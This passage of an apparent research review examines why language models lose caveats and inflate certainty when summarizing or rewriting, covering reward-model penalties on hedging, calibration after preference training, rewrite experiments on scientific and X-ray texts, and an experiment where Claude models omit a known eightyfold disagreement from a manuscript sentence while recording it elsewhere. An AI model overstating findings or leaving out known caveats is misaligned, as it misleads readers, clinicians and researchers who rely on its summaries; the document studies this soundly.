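All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. A language model trained on scores like these could learn to write briefly, which is easy to mistake for a trained preference against caveats.

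Length can't explain the hedging penalty, however. The newer models lost 23 to 31 points with the hedged prefix, which adds only seven words, and 7.5 to 25 points with roughly 300 words of padding. The two tests used different questions, but the loss per word was far larger for the hedge.

These reward models may not penalize length in general. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. Longer answers may often be better, so this doesn't show a bias towards length, but it does suggest that the penalty applies mainly to padding. These tests don't show whether a reward model would also penalize a sentence that isn't padding, such as one saying that a trial had no placebo group.

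### Do language models pick up the bias?

A biased reward model matters only if training on its scores changes the language model's wording. Fein and colleagues didn't train any language models, and they point out that the starting model and the training method may matter too.

In an early comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: a base model, one trained to imitate good answers, and one that had also had preference training. They asked multiple-choice questions and mostly asked the model to state how certain it was. The first two versions produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version with preference training produced more expressions of certainty than hedges. This suggests that preference training, rather than imitation of good answers, caused the change. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but that comparison was between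 a base model and a finished chat model, so it can't separate the effects of the two stages.

Later work has found the same shift in newer models. Leng and colleagues gave two models common-sense questions before and after preference training, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. The scores were spread out before the training and mostly at the top of the scale afterwards. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested the base and instruction-following versions of three models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, on three sets of questions. Stated confidence was higher in the instruction-following version in all nine comparisons. On simple science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

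As in the Llama 2 comparison, this difference between a base model and a finished one could have come from any stage of post-training. The rise in confidence can be an improvement when a model answers questions, though not when it relays someone else's claims. A model that is right 82% of the time is underconfident if it states 49% confidence, and 90% is closer to its accuracy. Its calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 33 points to 8.5.

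An experiment by Leng and colleagues comes closest to showing cause and effect. They corrected a reward model by training it further on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of the same answer, teaching it to score the high-confidence copy higher when the answer was good and lower when it was bad. Then they trained one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, using the same starting point and the same requests, some of which asked for a confidence score. On the common-sense questions, the Llama model's calibration error was 22 points with the original reward model and 12 points with the corrected one, while accuracy was about 77% in both cases. So changing how the reward model scored stated confidence changed the confidence the language model expressed.

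A second correction used the unmodified reward model but removed the confidence statement before scoring. High stated confidence then raised the reward for answers that scored above a running average and lowered it for those that scored below. On the same questions, the calibration error fell to about 5 points.

Ordinary preference training harmed calibration less than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it made calibration worse, but in their results for the Llama model, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the starting model. The model had become more accurate on many of the questions, which would make high confidence less misplaced. For the Mistral model, the changes were small and more often for the worse. The clearest harm came when the training requests asked for confidence scores and an uncorrected reward model graded them.

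### Training that increases hedging

Finished models still hedge, which they would almost never do if preference training gave every hedge a large penalty. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 answers from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Half the questions were factual, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half were contested, such as whether remote work is better than office work. An AI judge rated the hedging in each answer from 0 to 4. With no special instructions, the factual answers averaged 0.07 and the contested ones 1.59.

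Some of this is appropriate, since a statement about who wrote *Hamlet* needs little hedging. The paper also suggests that preference training taught the models to be careful with divisive subjects because judges prefer balanced answers on those subjects. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because it included no base models. It did show that the wording of a request can easily override the habit. When the models were told to give a straight answer with no qualifiers, the average for contested questions dropped to 0.43.

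The formulas can account for judges who like hedges in answers to some requests but not others. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so training can raise the reward for a hedge about remote work and lower it for a hedge about a capital city. The 60% in the worked example would then vary by kind of request and fall below 50% for some. Nobody has measured this percentage for "summarize this article".

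Reward models can also learn to favor hedges. Puri and Prakash studied how reward models come to prefer harmful advice, and as a control they trained one on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was always preferred. The politer answers also contained 37% more hedges. The correlation between the difference in two answers' scores and which one hedged more was 0.07 before this training and 0.26 afterwards.

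The researchers noticed this side effect while checking their data, and its cause is uncertain. The politer answers were also 29% longer, so both groups had nearly the same number of hedges per hundred words. The reward model might have learned to favor length or warmth, and hedges increased only as a result. Still, the result suggests that preference training doesn't inherently penalize hedging. The penalty depends on which answers the judges chose, and a thousand pairs were enough to shift it.

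Other researchers train models to express more doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses imitation training, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards.

### Whose doubt is it?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hedging about a model's own answers, not uncertainty stated in a source. A judge might find "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris" unhelpful but not object to "The authors suggest that the drug may reduce relapse".

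The penalty may still carry over to summaries, for two reasons. First, the two kinds of doubt share much of their vocabulary, including "may", "possibly" and "it appears". A reward model that has learned to mark down those words in answers might do the same in summaries, unless its training included examples where they belonged. Second, the hedging direction that Fein and colleagues found also affected scores beyond the short quiz answers they derived it from. In 257 cases from RewardBench 2, removing it changed which of two answers scored higher. GPT-5.1, rating the answers blind, found more expressed uncertainty in the newly favored ones (3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale). But these were answers to users' requests, not summaries chosen to test whether a source's hedges are kept.

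The AI reviewers in *Style over Substance?* penalized hedges on someone else's claims. But they were grading the papers themselves, and a reviewer may reasonably think less of a paper that presents its results as uncertain. Someone grading a summary should instead check whether it matches the source.

How carefully judges check summaries against the source probably matters a great deal. A judge who has the source open can see that "reduces" should have been "may reduce". A judge who has only the two summaries, or no time to go back to a long article, compares a crisp sentence with a cautious one and could choose the crisp one simply because they prefer plain wording.

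No published study appears to have compared how many caveats a base model and its preference-trained version keep when they summarize or paraphrase the same texts. That comparison would settle the question. The closest work is by Belem and colleagues, who studied rewriting, but all five models they tested had been through instruction training. Their results can show that finished models inflate certainty, but not which stage of training caused this.

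Another test would take less compute because it needs no training. Researchers could give a reward model an article and two summaries of equal length, one that keeps the source's "may" and one that replaces it with a word that expresses no doubt. If the model consistently scored the faithful summary lower, that would show that the penalty also applies to doubt relayed from a source. If it scored the faithful summary higher, the preference explanation would lose much of its support, at least for that reward model.

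Fein and colleagues' correction makes a stronger test possible. Researchers could tune one copy of a language model with the original reward model and another with the version that has the hedging direction removed, then have both summarize the same hedged sources at the same length. If the first copy dropped more hedges than the second, the reward for unhedged wording would be the likely cause.

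## Do caveats disappear when the text is not shortened?

A model can delete a hedge while making a text longer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit student essays about self-driving cars, and one set of instructions asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's edit dropped "perhaps" but lengthened the passage from 32 words to 47. Some of the extra words form a caveat the student didn't write, that America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

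That is a single example, and Abdulhai and colleagues didn't count hedges. Belem and colleagues, whose X-ray and scientific rewrites supplied many of the earlier examples, ran the closest thing to a direct test. They had five models rewrite single sentences as single sentences, producing nearly 12,000 rewrites, and measured how often a rewrite sounded more or less certain than its source.

### The texts and the instructions

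The scientific sources were 397 single-sentence findings, averaging about 29 words, from papers in fields such as biology and psychology. The medical sources were 800 sentences from 433 chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. Belem and colleagues used an automatic classifier to choose 400 that sounded uncertain and 400 that sounded certain, so the models could weaken confident sentences as well as strengthen hesitant ones.

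The models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also put it into simpler words. Every output had to be one sentence, but no prompt included an instruction to shorten the text. The simplification prompt did specify "concise" wording, but it also required the models to keep all the clinical information.

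The results for science and medicine are hard to compare because the ban on copying phrases applied only to the scientific paraphrases. With the X-ray sentences, a model could keep a radiologist's "could represent" word for word.

The five models were GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The first three are the small, cheap models in their families. Belem and colleagues tested some of the larger versions separately.

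### Measuring a change in certainty

To catch stronger verbs as well as lost hedges, Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each source with its rewrite and rate on a five-point scale which one presented its main finding more confidently. The model judged each pair twice, once in each order. If its two answers conflicted, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the reasoning behind both.

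To choose a judge, they had models write altered versions of scientific findings, some more certain than the original, some less certain and some equally certain. An early version of the judge picked the right direction for 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It did worse on sentences that were supposed to match. It called 62 of 100 a tie, rated 9 as more certain and 4 as less certain, and gave inconsistent answers on the other 25. Some of the changes that the judge detects are therefore tiny or imaginary, perhaps with a slight surplus of upward ones. (The matching sentences may also have drifted upwards themselves, since models wrote them.)

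Belem and colleagues then compared the judge with the 129 people mentioned earlier, who each rated 20 pairs and had low agreement. The judge agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another, and its ratings were closer to the group's average than those of older automatic measures. When people disagree this much, the verdict on any one sentence means little, but thousands of verdicts can still show an overall tendency.

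### Which way does certainty move?

Depending on the model and the task, certainty changed in 37.5% to 75% of the science rewrites and in 12.5% to 38.3% of the X-ray rewrites. These figures count changes in both directions. To show the lean, the table gives the number of claims that gained certainty for each one that lost it, so 1 means no lean:

| Model | Scientific findings | X-ray sentences | Whole abstracts | Whole X-ray findings |
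|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

On single sentences, Claude, Gemini and Qwen strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on the scientific findings. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano strengthened claims much more often than it weakened them, and Llama was the only model that weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

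Llama's result may come from the judge. Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with an older classifier, which scores the original and the paraphrase separately instead of comparing them. By that measure, Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of its X-ray paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%. The classifier was trained on scientific papers, so it isn't clearly more accurate on radiology, but because the two measures disagree about the direction, the evidence that Llama is an exception is weak. On the science rewrites, the two measures mostly agreed on the direction, although the classifier found fewer changes.

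The last two columns come from longer texts. Belem and colleagues took 500 abstracts of papers from 2020, very likely all written by humans, and had the models either paraphrase each abstract at about the same length or summarize its findings in one sentence. They also used the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim to its counterpart in the new version, then compared how certain the two were. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims from abstracts, and it rose far more often than it fell. It changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences from X-ray reports.

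The ratio of 11.3 combines paraphrases with one-sentence summaries of texts that averaged 246 words, so we can't tell how much of the lean came from the shortening. Nobody has checked the matching procedure against human ratings. It also ignores claims with no counterpart, so it doesn't count the loss when a summary drops a sentence about the lack of a placebo group.

#### Confident sources

Heavily hedged sentences have little room to become less certain, so Belem and colleagues checked whether the lean toward certainty came only from them. They ranked the scientific findings by how certain they sounded, using the judge's comparisons and a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties, and compared the 100 least certain with the 100 most certain. A sentence about models that "suggest opossum expansion may be facilitated by agricultural land development" ranked near the bottom, and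 a count of the tweets sent from Monterrey on the day of an attack on a casino ranked near the top.

Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain. If the limits of the scale were the only cause, the two percentages should be about the same. Apart from Llama, the models showed a similar gap on the X-ray sentences, strengthening 25% to 30% of the uncertain ones and weakening fewer than 16% of the certain ones.

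Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that already sounded confident. One finding was that three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an industry code. Claude wrote that they had "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which presents an opinion as a fact. The compression explanation doesn't predict this change, because "identified" is no shorter than "perceived".

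#### How large are the changes?

Most of the changes are slight, so the results don't show that models seriously misstate most findings. The judge could rate one text as "slightly" or "clearly" more confident than the other, and the headline figures count both. When Belem and colleagues counted only the clear cases, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still clearly raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they clearly lowered it.

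A slight change can still matter in medicine if it leads a doctor to skip a follow-up scan. Belem and colleagues didn't test whether readers acted differently on the rewritten sentences.

#### Larger models

For cost reasons, the larger models did only the news rewrites and the X-ray paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty rose and fell:

| Model | News: rose | News: fell | X-ray: rose | X-ray: fell |
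|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models strengthened fewer findings in the news task, but size made no consistent difference elsewhere. The most surprising result is that GPT-5.4, writing as a journalist, weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. GPT-5.4 mini also weakened findings more often than it strengthened them. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge and may have misread its own family's style, but the older classifier also found that it weakened findings in more of its news rewrites (16.4%) than it strengthened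 them in (10.8%).

These results don't fit well with a simple version of the preference explanation, in which judges always reward confidence and every model trained on their preferences learns to inflate claims. GPT-5.4 leaned towards caution in news and towards certainty in X-ray paraphrases. A model may learn different habits for different requests, which the formulas of preference training allow. If so, we can't predict which way a model will lean on a given task just from knowing that it has had preference training.

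### Does shortening account for the rise?

No prompt set a word limit, but a model can shorten a text without being asked. If most outputs were shorter than their sources, lost words could explain the rise in certainty. Belem and colleagues checked this in two ways.

They began with a regression to estimate how four factors contributed to whether a rewrite gained certainty: how much its length had changed relative to the source, how similar in meaning the two texts were, which model wrote the rewrite, and whether the task was news rewriting.

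The coefficient for length was −0.96, which means that certainty rose more often in outputs that were shorter relative to their sources. This is limited support for the compression explanation, because a model that deletes "may" for some other reason also produces a shorter sentence. The correlation would therefore exist even if nothing pushed the model to shorten the text.

The coefficient for news rewriting was 0.74, so news rewrites were more likely to gain certainty even when the model, the change in length and the similarity to the source were the same. If the regression measured length changes as fractions of the source's length, we can divide 0.74 by the length coefficient, 0.96, to get 0.77. Asking for a news sentence would then raise the chance of gaining certainty about as much as cutting 77% of the words.

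However, the news coefficient compares one task with another. It shows that length doesn't account for the extra inflation in news rewriting, but not whether an ordinary paraphrase would inflate certainty if its length stayed the same.

The other, simpler check covered only outputs within one word of the source's length. For several models, certainty rose in roughly 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that met this limit. Across news rewrites of every length, the figure was about 49% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so matching the length seems to have made little difference.

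A gap of one word is enough to lose a "may", so this check doesn't exclude every deletion. But at the density given earlier, the scientific findings had only about 0.45 hedging words or phrases per sentence, so fewer than half of the sentences could have had one. Deleting single hedges could produce a rise in half of the outputs only if the sentences in this subset had unusually many hedges and the models deleted nearly all of them. Many of the rises must have come from stronger wording.

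In the other tasks, whether outputs of matched length hedged more or less varied a lot from model to model. The strongest evidence that length is not the sole cause therefore comes only from news rewriting. Because outputs were limited to one sentence, a matched output may also have dropped its hedge to make room for other words.

#### Brief summaries and patient-friendly rewrites

A separate medical study supports the same conclusion. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) gave three models 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge notes, X-ray reports and pathology reports. The models wrote either a brief summary for the next clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Only the summary prompt included an instruction to be concise, so if lack of space were the main reason models drop hedges, the summaries should have lost more of them than the patient versions.

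The patient versions lost fewer conditions than the summaries did. When a condition was kept, the summaries matched the source's level of certainty 43% to 46% of the time, and the patient versions 34% to 39% of the time. In both tasks, about two in five of the kept conditions became definite statements, while only 1% to 2% became less certain than in the source.

The comparison has some problems. Du and colleagues don't report how long the outputs were, and they scored them using fixed lists of phrases such as "possible" and "cannot exclude". This method might count a patient version that says the doctors aren't sure yet as a definite statement, and such everyday wording is more likely in text for patients. More than a third of the phrases they tracked were firm denials such as "no evidence of", which aren't hedges. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap was in the same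 direction for all three models.

#### What follows for the two explanations

Compression can still explain some of the lost caveats, since shorter outputs gained certainty more often. But it can't be the only cause, because certainty also rose in news rewrites that were as long as their sources. Belem and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

A trained preference for assertive answers would produce this kind of rise, and reward models' bias against hedges makes this explanation plausible. But any habit of writing confidently would have the same effect, wherever the model learned it. Belem and colleagues tested no base models and don't attribute the rise to post-training.

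### Is it the style of science news?

Averaged over the five models, certainty rose in 39.7% of the news rewrites and 26.7% of the paraphrases of the same findings. The same models wrote both sets, so the difference must come from the request. Learning from newspapers how science journalism sounds could produce this pattern, and so could training in which judges rewarded lively prose when someone asked for a news story.

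The models changed the certainty of scientific findings more often than journalists did, which suggests that they weren't simply copying average news writing. Belem and colleagues had a sentence from a real news story about each finding, and they ran the same judge on those sentences. Certainty differed from the paper in 23.9% of the journalists' sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

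Journalists may not lean towards certainty on average. The University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2022) described a large study in which journalists tended to temper scientific claims rather than exaggerate them. If that is typical, we would not expect a model that copied journalists faithfully to strengthen findings. A model that does strengthen them might have picked up an exaggerated version of science news from its most sensational examples, or from a request that mentions a famous newspaper.

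The comparison probably makes journalists look a little better than they are. Belem and colleagues used only findings whose news sentence had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the information in the paper, which loose or exaggerated coverage is less likely to do. The journalists also had more room, more background knowledge and an editor, while the models had one sentence and no context. Belem and colleagues therefore treat the 23.9% as a rough check on size, not a controlled comparison.

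Imitating journalism also can't explain the changes in the paraphrases, since their prompts didn't mention news. Certainty changed in about half of the scientific paraphrases, and it rose 1.4 times as often as it fell. The ban on copying phrases could explain many of these changes, but not why increases were more common. News style can't explain the X-ray results either, and a model that imitated radiologists would keep their expressions of doubt.

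### Is it chance, or what the model believes?

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely candidates, favouring the more probable ones. Some changes in certainty could therefore be due to chance, as when a model writes "proves" where it would normally write "suggests". To test this, Belem and colleagues repeated the science tasks with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. Distortion rose by 9% to 20% depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were towards certainty.

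So randomness slightly weakened the tendency toward confident wording. A model's most probable wording is more confident than its typical output, which suggests that the model has learned this tendency. The tendency would be learned under both the preference explanation and the imitation explanation. A user who turns randomness off to get more dependable summaries could therefore get summaries that overstate more.

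Beliefs about the subject don't seem to be responsible either, given the near-zero correlation described earlier, but familiarity with it might be. Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort science more than radiology because they were trained on many sentences like "exercise improves mood" and reproduce the usual phrasing. Radiology reports describe particular patients, whose findings the models can't have seen before. The suggestion is reasonable, but the ban on copying phrases applied only to the scientific paraphrases, and that ban could explain part of the difference.

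### Rewriting the rewrite

If a model strengthens a claim a little with each rewrite, a guess might eventually become a statement of fact. To test this, Belem and colleagues compared every version in their five-round chains with the original source.

For the scientific findings, the shares of strengthened and weakened sentences both jumped in the first round and then stayed about level. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had weakened barely changed. Once an X-ray sentence had become more certain than its source, it rarely went back, whereas weakened sentences quite often ended up more certain than the source.

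The share of strengthened sentences grew more slowly than simple repetition would suggest. If each round had independently strengthened a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total after five rounds would have been 67%. Half of the strengthening happened in the first round. Some sentences seem less likely to be strengthened, probably in part because half of the sentences were confident to begin with.

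The fields may differ because the X-ray sources were more heavily hedged, so more hedging remained to be weakened after the first round. Belem and colleagues offer this as a description and do not demonstrate that it is the cause. A model also can't restore a lost hedge, because each round starts from the previous output alone.

Over much longer chains, certainty settles at a moderate level rather than continuing to rise. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 steps, with each step seeing only the previous message. Hesitant texts became more certain, and emphatic ones became less so.

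The instruction in those chains was to share "the important parts", so the texts also shrank. In a related experiment with the same instruction, a 195-word news article kept only about 9 of 26 tracked details, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The chains are therefore a poor test of whether caveats disappear when length is fixed.

Still, convergence could explain several results from Belem and colleagues. Suppose each model has a default level of confidence for a given kind of text and moves whatever it rewrites towards that level. It would strengthen hesitant findings and weaken some emphatic ones, as most of the models did. The changes would stop once a sentence reached the default, which might be why the scientific findings settled after one round. If the default is more confident than most sources, strengthening would be more common than weakening. Under this explanation, GPT-5.4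 would have a lower default for news than Claude or Gemini. Nobody has tested this idea directly, and it leaves open whether the default comes from pretraining or from later rewards.

### Telling the model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues also added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (make things up), and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

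With all three instructions, the share of texts whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The instructions about meaning and hallucination reduced gains and losses of certainty by about the same proportion, so the imbalance between them remained. The instruction about certainty mostly removed that imbalance, though about 19% of paraphrases still gained certainty and about as many lost it.

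This counts against a shortage of space as the cause of the lean toward stronger claims. The new instruction kept the one-sentence limit, yet it stopped models from strengthening claims more often than they weakened them. The outputs may have become somewhat longer, but less confident wording evidently also fit within the limit. The result is still consistent with a trained preference for assertive answers, because a clear instruction can outweigh a habit, as it did when models answered contested questions without qualifiers on request.

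The remaining 40% is harder to interpret. Some of it is probably judge error, since the judge's early version rated only 62 of 100 matching sentences as ties. The rest suggests that a model can express the right level of certainty on average while overstating it in some sentences and understating it in others. These errors cancel out in the averages but still affect someone reading a single summary.

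The clinical test had a similar outcome when Du and colleagues told models not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The summaries kept the source's level of certainty 56% to 63% of the time, up from 43% to 46%. The patient versions improved less, to between 43% and 48%. The longer prompt also asked models to keep the source's level of detail, and the outputs kept more conditions, so some of the improvement may have come from the models writing more.

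Difficulty in recognizing hedges explains only part of the remaining loss. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of five levels of certainty a short extract expressed, it was correct for 78% of extracts. When the same model rewrote documents for patients and was told to keep hedges, it preserved the level of certainty for only 46% of the conditions it mentioned. In the first test, its mistakes were mostly between neighboring levels such as "probable" and "possible", whereas in the rewrites its usual mistake was to drop the hedge altogether.

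## What happens to caveats when the word limit is tight?

Length limits do cause some losses. An AI assistant that works with someone for months can't reread every conversation, so some systems keep a running summary, which a model rewrites after each session. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested this design and nine other kinds of memory on long simulated histories. The summary was limited to about 2% of the conversations' word count. If a rewrite exceeded the limit by more than 10%, the model tried again, and if the second attempt was also too long, the software cut off the end.

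In one history, the user says in the fourth session that they are loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. After eight sessions, the summary by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was 340 words long, and the line about the brand began at word 136. After thirty sessions, the summary was 1,255 words long, and the line, barely reworded, began at word 1,164, only 91 words from the end. In each of the next five sessions, the model's rewrite of the summary was too long twice in a row, and the software removed between 159 and 630 words. By session 35 the summary no longer mentioned the brand, and when asked about it, the model answered "Not specified".

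A cut like this depends only on where text appears, so it removes facts and caveats alike. Zhu and colleagues tracked names and numbers, but the cut would also have removed a caveat in the same position, such as a note that a payment still needs approval. Caveats may be more likely to be cut than facts, because writers often put limitations after findings. Software that trims the end of such a summary would remove mostly caveats, even if the model that wrote it had no bias against them.

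The limit seems to have mattered a lot. After 50 sessions, the running summary kept by Claude Haiku 5.5 lacked 60% of the facts the researchers tracked. When the same model added and edited separate notes in a notebook with no word limit, only 1% were missing. The figures for GPT-6 Luna were 56% and 9%. But removing the limit didn't always help. The older GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts from its notebook, and in one history it deleted 86 notes in a single update.

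The prompt for the running summary required the model to preserve every name, number and date and to stay within the word limit, but the model couldn't do both.

### Keeping what today's question needs

Software can also shorten a text by keeping only what is relevant to the current question, but this can remove information needed for a later one. Yao and colleagues give an example using a seven-sentence paragraph about the poet Pushkin. When asked whether Pushkin was a published and recognized author, a model kept only the two sentences about his early success. It dropped the sentence about the government sending him away from the capital in 1820, so the shortened text lacked the answer to a later question about that year. A random selection of two sentences happened to include the dropped sentence.

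Across 300 paragraphs cut to a quarter of their length, this kind of selection beat random deletion by 11.4 points on the current question. Later questions showed no detectable gain on average because those that relied on some of the same sentences gained about 4 points, while those that relied on other sentences lost about 3. For the questions that lost accuracy, the selection kept 18% of the evidence, compared with the 25% that random deletion would keep on average.

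If caveats behave like other details, whether a model keeps them should depend on where they appear. A "may" inside the sentence that reports the finding stays with that sentence. The model is more likely to cut a separate sentence about the lack of a placebo group than a sentence picked at random, because it bears on a question that nobody has asked yet.

Summaries written by language models had the same weakness. Yao and colleagues had two models summarize the paragraphs for the current question, and a reader with only these summaries answered it about as accurately as one with the full text. On later questions, one model's summaries did worse than random deletion, and the other's were not detectably better. When the models wrote for unspecified later questions within the same limit, their summaries beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points. A summarizer can therefore keep more of what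 later readers need without extra space if it is told that there will be later readers.

The pattern didn't hold in articles about clinical trials, where selecting for one claim also helped with other claims, apparently because it kept more of their evidence too. None of these tests counted hedges. The closest result comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which Yao and colleagues cite. Programs that shorten an agent's working text kept about a sixth of the constraints that a user had set for the agent's later behavior. These constraints resemble a note about a missing approval because both seem irrelevant until they should stop an action.

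### One sentence about an eightyfold disagreement

Kim's experiment on scientific writing, introduced earlier, held the word limit fixed and changed the instructions. Predictions of the porous material's Henry's constant, which measures how much water it takes up per unit of pressure when little water is present, varied about eightyfold across twelve settings. These settings combined two descriptions of the forces in the material, three models of water and two ways of assigning electric charges. Seven predictions were below the experimental value and five were above it.

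The manuscript reported setting S5, whose prediction came closest to the experiment but was only 43% of the measured value. A table in the manuscript gave both numbers and their ratio. The other eleven predictions were in a separate file that the model could read but a reader of the manuscript would not see.

The model had to fill a gap in the draft with a sentence of at most 25 words that named the setting. Kim counted the sentence as qualified if it put a number on either S5's disagreement with the experiment or the spread across the twelve settings. There were 30 attempts for each combination of model and instructions, and the table gives the number that produced a qualified text:

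| Instructions | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole section freely | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Write one sentence | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Write one sentence and a note for the group's repository | 30 | 30 | not run |
| The same, with the detailed comparison assigned to the repository | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the comparison assigned to the repository "rather than" the manuscript | 1 | 2 | 1 |

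The most informative comparison is between asking for a sentence and a note, and asking for both while assigning the detailed comparison to the note. The two sets of instructions differed by a single line, and that line didn't forbid a brief caveat in the manuscript. Yet Sonnet went from 30 qualified sentences to none, and Opus from 30 to 23. (With no successes in 30 attempts, Sonnet's true rate could still be as high as about 12%.)

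Sonnet included a numerical qualification in the repository note in 29 of the 30 attempts, so it had detected the disagreement between the predictions. But none of its 30 manuscript sentences told readers that the predictions disagreed, even without giving a number.

The word limit was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. There was also enough room to include the caveat and direct readers to the repository. "These results use parameter set S5; across the twelve settings tested, predictions varied by a factor of about eighty" has 19 words, and "details in the group repository" adds five. Opus didn't keep its caveats by ignoring the limit. An automated check of 120 sentences by Opus and Sonnet, including all those written with the comparison assigned to the repository, found that 117 were short enough.

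#### What the limit did cost

The limit did affect which caveat Sonnet chose. Sonnet described the spread across settings every time it wrote the section freely, but never when it wrote only the single sentence. Instead, 25 of the 30 single sentences put a number on S5's disagreement with the experiment. That caveat is less useful to a reader, because the table already gave S5's ratio to the measured value, while the spread appeared nowhere in the manuscript. Opus included the spread in all 30 of its single sentences, so which caveat survives a tight limit depends on the model.

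Haiku's results look most like what the compression explanation predicts, with 23 qualified texts when it wrote freely and none when it had 25 words. They support that explanation only modestly, because the free task asked for a whole section, while the short one asked for a sentence naming the setting, which gives a writer less reason to mention a disagreement. Haiku also had trouble with the format. Three of its 30 attempts at the single sentence contained no identifiable manuscript text, as did 16 attempts when the comparison was assigned to the repository.

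Kim repeated the experiment with invented data, in which six calculation methods ranked four materials by how strongly they hold carbon dioxide. Three methods agreed with the stated experimental ranking and three swapped two of the materials. Opus and Sonnet always gave a numerical qualification when writing freely. In a single sentence, Opus did so 8 times out of 30 and Sonnet 21 times. These counts changed little, to 12 and 22, when the models were also asked for a repository note, but fell to 4 and 1 when the comparison was assigned to that note. Opus mentioned the swapped ranking in 16 sentences before the comparison was assigned to the note and in none afterwards.

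In this second case, the short format itself led Opus to omit the caveat, possibly because the manuscript's table already showed the results of all six methods and a caveat in the sentence would have repeated them. The table also made the omission less harmful.

### Does it matter where the details go?

If Sonnet dropped the caveat to save space, the name of the place that holds the full comparison shouldn't matter. Kim tested this with the water data by replacing the group repository with the paper's Supporting Information, a supplement that readers can download, or with the model's own working notes. The limit remained 25 words. The counts are again out of 30:

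| Where the comparison goes | Opus, assigned there | Sonnet, assigned there | Opus, there "rather than" in the manuscript | Sonnet, there "rather than" in the manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group repository | 23 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Supporting Information | 23 | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Model's own working notes | 30 | 28 | 17 | 28 |

A careful writer might keep the caveat in the manuscript when readers can't see the other document. That would explain the high counts for working notes, but not the low counts for the repository, which readers weren't assumed to see either. Kim tested this by telling the models either that the repository was closed to readers or that it was public. Sonnet produced no qualified sentences in either case, while Opus produced 23 when the repository was closed and 21 when it was public.

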